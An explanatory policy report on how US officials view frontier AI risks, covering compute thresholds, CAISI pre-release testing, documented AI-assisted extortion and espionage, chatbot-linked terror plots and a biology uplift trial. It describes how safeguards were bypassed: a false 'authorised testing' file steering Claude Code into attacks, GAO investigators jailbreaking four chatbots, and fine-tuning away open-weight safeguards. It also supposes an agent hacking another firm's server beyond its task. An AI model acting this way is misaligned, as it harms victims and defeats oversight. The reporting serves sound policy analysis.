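# How US policymakers see the risks of frontier AI models: misuse, cyber capability and testing before release

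## Background: the risks, the agencies and the policy before 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text and software, and when developers connect them to other tools, they can work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. US officials and legislators have treated the most capable of these models as a national security matter since 2023, and with much more urgency since April 2026. They disagree about how large the dangers are and whether the government should examine a model before its public release.

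Official papers from 2023 and 2024 use the term "dual-use foundation model" for much the same thing. When the term first appeared, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, illustrated it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model (CNAS, 2023).

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model. For example, someone with no training in microbiology might ask a chatbot how to grow and spread a pathogen, then act on a correct answer. Loss of control is harm caused by a model or agent acting outside what its developer or user authorised. For example, a company might tell an agent to test the security of the company's server, and the agent might break into another firm's server to finish the task faster. Vetting customers or refusing harmful requests would not prevent this, because the company meant no harm. Prevention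 must come from how the developer trains the agent or from limits placed on it.

Worries about misuse centre on non-state actors, such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone attackers. A lone attacker usually lacks the experts that a state weapons programme employs, and a capable model might fill that gap. A model's uplift is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what their existing tools allow. Even an alarming answer gives almost no uplift if it only repeats what is in a library book.

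Developers try to limit uplift with safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model can remove the safeguards. Pre-release testing, called pre-deployment evaluation in official documents, means evaluating a model before the public can use it. Testers examine the most dangerous things the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail.

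Both kinds of risk were in federal policy from the start. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a dual-use foundation model partly by the danger it could pose, and gave three examples. Such a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because people often find ways around them.

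### Which agency does what

By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no law that let any agency license a frontier model. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the federal approach as largely one of voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and existing authorities (powers that Congress had granted for other purposes).

Three parts of the Commerce Department matter most. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance, which are mostly voluntary for companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests models. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists CAISI's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national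 security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and surveys the defence industrial base, and it can compel companies to answer its surveys.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, has classified knowledge of how attackers break into computer systems. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, it leads the work on a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but it mainly offers advice and services to the private owners of power grids and hospitals. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy across all these agencies.

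The Treasury Department has a role because banks are among the most lucrative targets for hackers. President Biden gave it 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI. In 2026 President Trump put it in charge of forming a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director.

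Congress, like the executive branch, splits responsibility for AI among several bodies. The House Science Committee (2026), which oversees NIST and therefore CAISI, scheduled a hearing on the administration's AI plan for January 14, 2026. The armed services and intelligence committees oversee the NSA, and the homeland security committees oversee CISA. No statute establishes CAISI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, some lawmakers had drafted bills to make it permanent in law, but none had passed by May 2026. A commerce secretary can therefore rename it and change its tasks by announcement, as one did in 2025.

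### Executive Order 14110 and the compute threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He based its most forceful provision on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company developing or intending to develop a dual-use foundation model. Each company had to describe its training activities and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned parameters a thief would need to copy the model) and how it guarded them. The reports had to include the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws.

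Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies were to report any tests they had already run on a few named dangers. These included help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The provision required companies to report but gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or forbid a release.

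Nobody can know what a model can do before it exists, so the White House based the reporting duty on computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough links between them.

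This kind of compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, engineers estimate this number as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. A cluster just large enough to require reporting under the order would need about twelve days to do this at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at that speed.

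A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an international mechanism to pause AI development, defends the threshold for this reason as an objective and early, though indirect, proxy for risk. It argues that tests cannot be the main trigger because they cannot account for every danger, but that they can help regulators decide where to set the threshold. The European Union reasoned similarly in its AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk.

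The threshold goes out of date quickly, however, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability required 10^26 operations in October 2023, a developer could reproduce it two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the slow rate, or about 3 × 10^22 at the fast rate. Both figures are well below the American threshold. The gap between the two estimates is so wide that no official could have written a sound schedule in advance for lowering the threshold.

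Developers can also gain capability without a large training run of their own. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute for inference. Inference is the computation a model performs while it answers, and a developer can increase it by letting the model reason at length or produce many answers and keep the best. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a large one, is another way to stay under a threshold, because the small model gains much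 of the large one's capability with little training compute. Regulators also depend on companies to report training compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily disclose it or even track it.

Critics draw different conclusions from these gaps. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* more mildly calls a threshold a useful first screen for models that deserve attention, but insufficient as a system of governance. The milder judgement fits Executive Order 14110 better, because Biden had made its threshold provisional and told the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly. But an update could only change the number, so a small, cheaply modified model with dangerous skills would still have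 fallen below it.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was the first attempt at a permanent rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed it in September 2024, four months before the presidency changed hands. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then have sent them further questions. The proposal raised the network speed at which a cluster would be covered from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and kept the 10^26 threshold for models.

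### Revocation, a new name and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set the goal of "global AI dominance" and told three presidential advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with that goal, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

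The AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST since 2023, was created under Biden and survived the review. In 2024 it had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would become CAISI. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

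Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on misuse, since CAISI was still to test for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao has the stronger case on loss of control, because Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" and the examples did not include the evasion of human control, which Biden had written into his definition.

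On July 23, 2025, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which contains both of the administration's attitudes. The introduction and first chapter, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, criticize red tape and say that Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" suggests that the objection was to where the order might lead, since a duty to file reports was hardly onerous for companies of this size. The administration also promised a supportive environment for open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. Caleb Withers of CNAS observed that this arguably left room for later restrictions.

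America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. In line with a policy of competition, it reasons that because America leads, the dangers in American models show what foreign adversaries will soon possess. It therefore recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models in partnership with developers, that agencies recruit leading AI researchers, and that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing intelligence on threats to AI security. The plan treats loss of control mainly as a research problem. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes the model hard to rely on where lives are at stake, and proposes a research programme on interpretability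 and control under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

People who otherwise wanted different things from AI policy liked the AI Action Plan's pages on evaluation. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, put them first among the promising recommendations. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the emphasis appropriate in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. Agreement was easy while the tests were voluntary. The plan did not require developers to report a training run or submit a model, and at the end of 2025 no federal rule did either.

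In 2026 the administration began asking developers for access to their models. On May 5 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements. Tom's Hardware noted that, a day earlier, press reports had said the White House was considering a mandatory review because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, does not require such a review. It invites developers to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.

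Some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service. Biden's order required companies to report on their own tests, whereas Trump's asked them to give the government their models before release so that it could run its own tests, but left them free to refuse. That request reaches further into a developer's business than the reporting requirement did. The change is puzzling because the administration had rejected mandatory reporting less than seventeen months earlier.

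## Criminals and terrorists who use AI models

The argument for testing models before release depends partly on who would misuse them. States can train or hire people with the skills to do serious harm. Officials single out non-state actors because many of them already want to do such harm but lack the skills, which a model might supply.

States are also easier to deter than criminals or terrorists, because other governments can threaten their territory, trade and armed forces in return. Criminal gangs often work from countries that will not extradite them, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

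A small gain in skill could multiply the number of attackers. Suppose 1,000 people would like to steal companies' data and demand money for it, but only 2% of them, or 20 people, are competent enough to succeed. If a model raises that share to 6%, there are 60 attackers, although nobody's intentions have changed. A state hacking unit whose members are all competent already would not gain attackers this way, though a model might make them faster.

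The result depends most on the model's uplift, the rise from 2% to 6%, which is very hard to measure because real criminals don't take part in trials. The example also assumes that the other 980 fail because they lack skill, when some would lose their nerve or have no way to launder a ransom. It treats every attacker as equally harmful, but if each of the 40 newcomers did half as much damage as an experienced attacker, total damage would double instead of tripling. Defenders can use models as well, and if they stopped half of the 60, only ten more attackers would succeed than before. On the other hand, easier crime might tempt more than 1,000 people to try.

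Terrorism involves far fewer people. Among 50 would-be bombers, the same percentages would raise the number of competent attackers from one to three. Officials still worry about terrorism because each attacker could kill many people.

### Extortion and data theft

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published unusually detailed accounts of criminals using its model. An early one appears in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal whom the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a data-extortion campaign that may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

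The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. After copying a victim's files, it analysed the victim's finances to choose a ransom and wrote a note threatening to publish the stolen data. Most of the notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic gave no figure for ransoms paid.

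The criminal in this campaign already had preferred methods and tools and used the model mainly for labour, which let one person do the work of a team.

The same report describes a ransomware seller who better fits the argument about unskilled criminals. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them, and writing it normally takes knowledge of cryptography and of how Windows works internally. The seller, based in Britain, offered kits on dark-web forums for $400 to $1,200 but appeared unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. If Anthropic is right about the seller, Claude enabled someone who could not have made ransomware alone to supply it to other criminals. Anthropic did not report any victims of the kits.

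The thefts were larger and faster a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to leak it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for access keys that programmers had left in by mistake. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That operation also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. ShinyHunters had already carried out large thefts, so the model probably increased the group's speed more than its skill.

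The 2026 case closest to the lone attacker officials fear involved a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029. In the spring, the activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to help write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and to build a search engine that let anyone look up by name people affiliated with the targeted political movement. It is unclear how much of this the activist could have done unaided, but one person would have struggled to do it all in a month.

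The activist's campaign used stolen API keys, the codes that connect a paying customer's software to a model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. This is a problem for any policy that relies on developers vetting their customers. A Russian-speaking extortionist, GTG-50020, also tried and failed to reach a Claude model before its release, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days.

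Anthropic's cases support a narrower claim than its conclusion that non-state actors now have capabilities that only states could previously reach. The company acknowledges that the attackers relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. The large change was in the labor required, because one operator could handle dozens of victims at once. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, and it sees only what happens on its own products.

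*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

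Users' skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the differences in risk. This fits the claim that less skilled people are now doing dangerous things. But the measurement is rough because Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Most of these users were still preparing attacks, with 69% using the model to develop tools, mostly malware, and 6.5% using it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

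### GTG-1002, a state-linked campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum score of 100.

Its operators connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and gave it broad objectives. The agent mapped a network, then used a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud. There it collected access keys, used them to reach other systems, and changed its approach when it encountered unexpected software. The operators kept control of the final step, downloading the stolen data to their own machine.

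These operators already knew how to hack and used the model to gain speed and labour, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates later did. They used 30 distinct techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts in the sample each used about as many, so counting techniques would not have singled them out. They differed because they built software around the model that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions.

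Criminals can obtain similar software. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download a framework such as PentAGI that reproduces much of it. In less than a year, a method that had looked like a sign of state espionage had spread to gangs and a lone activist.

States can lack skill too, which makes the contrast that officials draw less clear. Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Korean operatives who seemed unable to write code without Claude but held remote programming jobs at Western technology companies, earning money for the regime's weapons programmes. Previously, North Korea could place only as many workers as it could train over several years. The model increased the number of competent people available to the government, much as in the example of the extortionists.

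### Terrorist plots and chatbots

There is less evidence on terrorism. On January 1, 2025, a soldier in the army's special forces blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and police said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings. Because of his military background, he probably knew more about explosives than most attackers, so ChatGPT seems to have added almost nothing to his ability to carry out the attack.

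In May 2025 a man died setting off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He may have learned something he needed from it, but he still had to get the chemicals elsewhere, and prosecutors charged a second man with sending them to him.

Other plotters have also consulted chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Many other people use these tools too, and the count does not show how many of the plots would have failed without them. ICCT also cites more direct evidence that chatbots help attackers. In interviews for a Cambridge University project, militants of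 Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they had used chatbots to make their bombs more powerful, though they had some reason to boast.

Armed groups have also tried to use models to design weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had found six attempts to develop software for conventional weapons, including missiles, armed drones and bombs. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where the context pointed to the Houthi militia. The Houthis hold territory and field an army, so they are somewhere between a terrorist group and a state.

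A lawsuit against Google challenges the assumption that attackers form their intentions before they turn to a chatbot. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went to Miami airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck that he believed was carrying a humanoid robot. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself. According to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*, his family alleges that the Gemini chatbot drew him into a conspiracy theory and gave him the mission. Google answered that the conversations were part of a long role-play. If the family is right, filters that look for users with violent aims would have caught this case late, because he started using Gemini for help with travel plans and writing.

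### Tests of the safeguards

Real plots provide little evidence about uplift, so much of the debate relies on staged tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran the tests that most alarmed lawmakers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, gives the results of four covert tests, one each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users without telling the developers. They randomly assigned two of the four chatbots to plan a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four interfered at some point by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that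 they obtained each plan in less than 12 hours and that each targeted a specific hotel, convention center or substation. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander had read one recipe and confirmed that the device would detonate.

The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products. No second team planned the same attacks with only a search engine, so it is unknown how much the chatbots added. Walsh emphasized that the chatbots cut work that normally takes weeks or months to hours. He also pointed out that a chatbot cannot go out and buy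 supplies for an attacker.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran an earlier test of ten popular chatbots with CNN in late 2025. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Months later GAO's investigators got past Claude's safeguards as well, so a chatbot that usually refuses a naive user may still help a persistent one.

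### What Congress and the administration have done

That April, researchers from the Department of Homeland Security had shown lawmakers AI models with their safeguards disabled, which produced detailed instructions for terrorist attacks, bombs and cyberattacks, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026). The demonstration did not establish whether terrorists were getting such help from AI models, or whether the instructions were better than what they could already find.

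A month earlier, Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, had asked GAO how AI had changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities. In his letter of March 17, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, he also asked how law enforcement and intelligence agencies had adapted and how they worked with technology companies. GAO's covert tests, which Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had requested separately, measured what investigators could extract from chatbots, not what extremists had done with them, so they do not answer his questions.

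Pfluger also sponsored the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to produce an annual assessment for five years, including an analysis of the previous year's incidents, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill (2025). The bill would place no duty on developers. Its House committee approved it 21 to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on November 19, 2025, according to LegiScan's record of the bill (2025).

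The bill then stalled in the Senate. Rick Scott of Florida and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a Senate version on June 11, 2026, but in September LegiScan still listed no action on it beyond referral to committee. Both bills will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027. That would be a greater loss than the bill's modest requirements suggest, because Congress would learn more about uplift from a yearly count of real incidents than from another staged test.

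When the new Congress begins, Hassan, a Democrat, will chair the committee that holds both bills. After the GAO findings, she called a major AI-assisted attack "a question of when — not if" unless Congress legislates, and promised that one of the committee's first hearings would examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. The administration has turned to criminal law, and Trump's June 2026 order includes an instruction to prosecute AI-enabled crime.

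### Open-weight models

Anthropic could see the activity in all the cases it reported. It banned the accounts and, where appropriate, shared its findings with the authorities. No supplier monitors a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private or rented machines, and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The criminal can also remove the safeguards by training the model further on examples of harmful requests answered in full until it stops refusing. The documented cases probably understate the misuse of open-weight models, since most of the detail comes from a company that sells a closed one.

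Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models in capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both are broad estimates, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which limits what testing can achieve if it covers only US companies. Suppose American testers find a dangerous skill in a closed model one month before its release, and the developer adds safeguards that work perfectly. On the two estimates, an open-weight model with much the same skill would be available to everyone about five to eight months after the discovery. American testers could examine that model once it was public, but they could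 not delay its release or require safeguards that users could not remove. The testing would still be worth doing, because it would give software makers time to repair flaws and hospitals time to install the repairs, but it would help only if someone acted on the results.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on October 1, 2026. The bill would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reported. It went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. The bill might protect federal agencies from hidden flaws or unreliable behaviour in Chinese models, but it would do nothing about the misuse described here, because extortionists can run the models on other devices.

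In July 2026 the White House and Congress were considering ways to ban or severely limit open-weight models and faced overwhelming opposition from Silicon Valley, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026). The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI prompted the discussions. The article called Kimi K3 the world's leading open-weight model, and its headline warned that Congress might stop the United States from catching up.

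Supporters of open models have arguments besides competition. Independent researchers who have a model's parameters can inspect and test it without the developer's permission. A hospital or bank can run it on its own machines and keep confidential records away from an outside company. Small security firms can adapt it for defence without waiting for a developer to approve them as customers. A ban on American open-weight models would deprive law-abiding users of these benefits or push them towards Chinese models, while criminals could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

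That last argument is a strong one against banning an American model no more capable than Kimi K3, because its release would give criminals almost nothing new. The argument fails for an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones. Releasing such a model would give attackers its capabilities several months sooner, and defenders would lose that time.

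## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Officials rank help with biological and chemical weapons among the worst dangers of frontier models because one successful attack could kill far more people than a bomb. Few people have ever tried to kill with these weapons, and most known attempts killed few people or none. But an infectious disease could spread from its first victims to people the attacker never came near. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, though it could reach a great many in a crowded building.

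Officials can learn something about extortion by counting incidents, but almost nothing about biological and chemical weapons. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, but in nearly every year nobody dies. Even if AI models doubled the chance, an official would probably never see such an attack. Officials therefore have to rely on experiments and on judgements about who could carry out an attack.

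Lack of skill has stopped or weakened many attempts. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had also attempted biological attacks, which caused no known deaths. After anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at an army laboratory.

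People with the training to make a biological weapon seldom want to commit mass murder. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who thinks the first question about terrorism is why it is so rare, and answers that most people don't want to commit it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a large number of people may want to commit mass murder, and that a model could give them the expertise they lack. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack of the kind he fears, so his concern rests on reasoning about what models can do and who might use them.

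Some of the experts AI companies hire to test their models share this concern. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had produced parts of an attack plan unprompted and was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Even an expert who can tell that an answer is correct can't easily judge what a beginner could do with it.

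### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether AI models help beginners do biology work in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

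The participants attempted five tasks, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that simulates how a biologist produces a virus from its genetic code. Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) turned off. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute and did not test how well safeguards work. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

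Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference was far from statistically significant.

The AI group did better on most other measures. On growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who had attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. These results deserve less weight than the main one, because researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance.

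Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, then about 42% could do it with AI under the central estimate, with a range from 22% to 79% across the interval. The trial is therefore compatible with AI having hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal, though they estimated an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit.

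### Why the result does not settle the question

So few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could have changed the main result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

The researchers chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but far fewer did. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. The result still counts against the boldest claims, that a chatbot in mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists.

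The models are also old by now. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. However, the first trial has been re-examined.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out where the participants had gone wrong. The study, by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research institute, focused on assembling DNA. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which a model could in principle do for them.

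Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used a wrong method. These 31 people, out of the 48 who requested materials and failed, had plans that could not have worked however well they carried them out. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

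Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures and handle badly written questions better. They reasonably expect a new trial to find more uplift. But they did not test these models with a new group of beginners, and some of the 31 might have failed in the lab even with a good plan. The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, in which case 41% overstates what the others would have achieved.

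Models had looked much stronger in written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, drawn from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the test, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have used weaker models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that beginners fail to get much of what a model knows out of it. They may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

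### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think the real limits are materials and tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. An experimenter must work out why a delicate procedure has failed and how to fix it.

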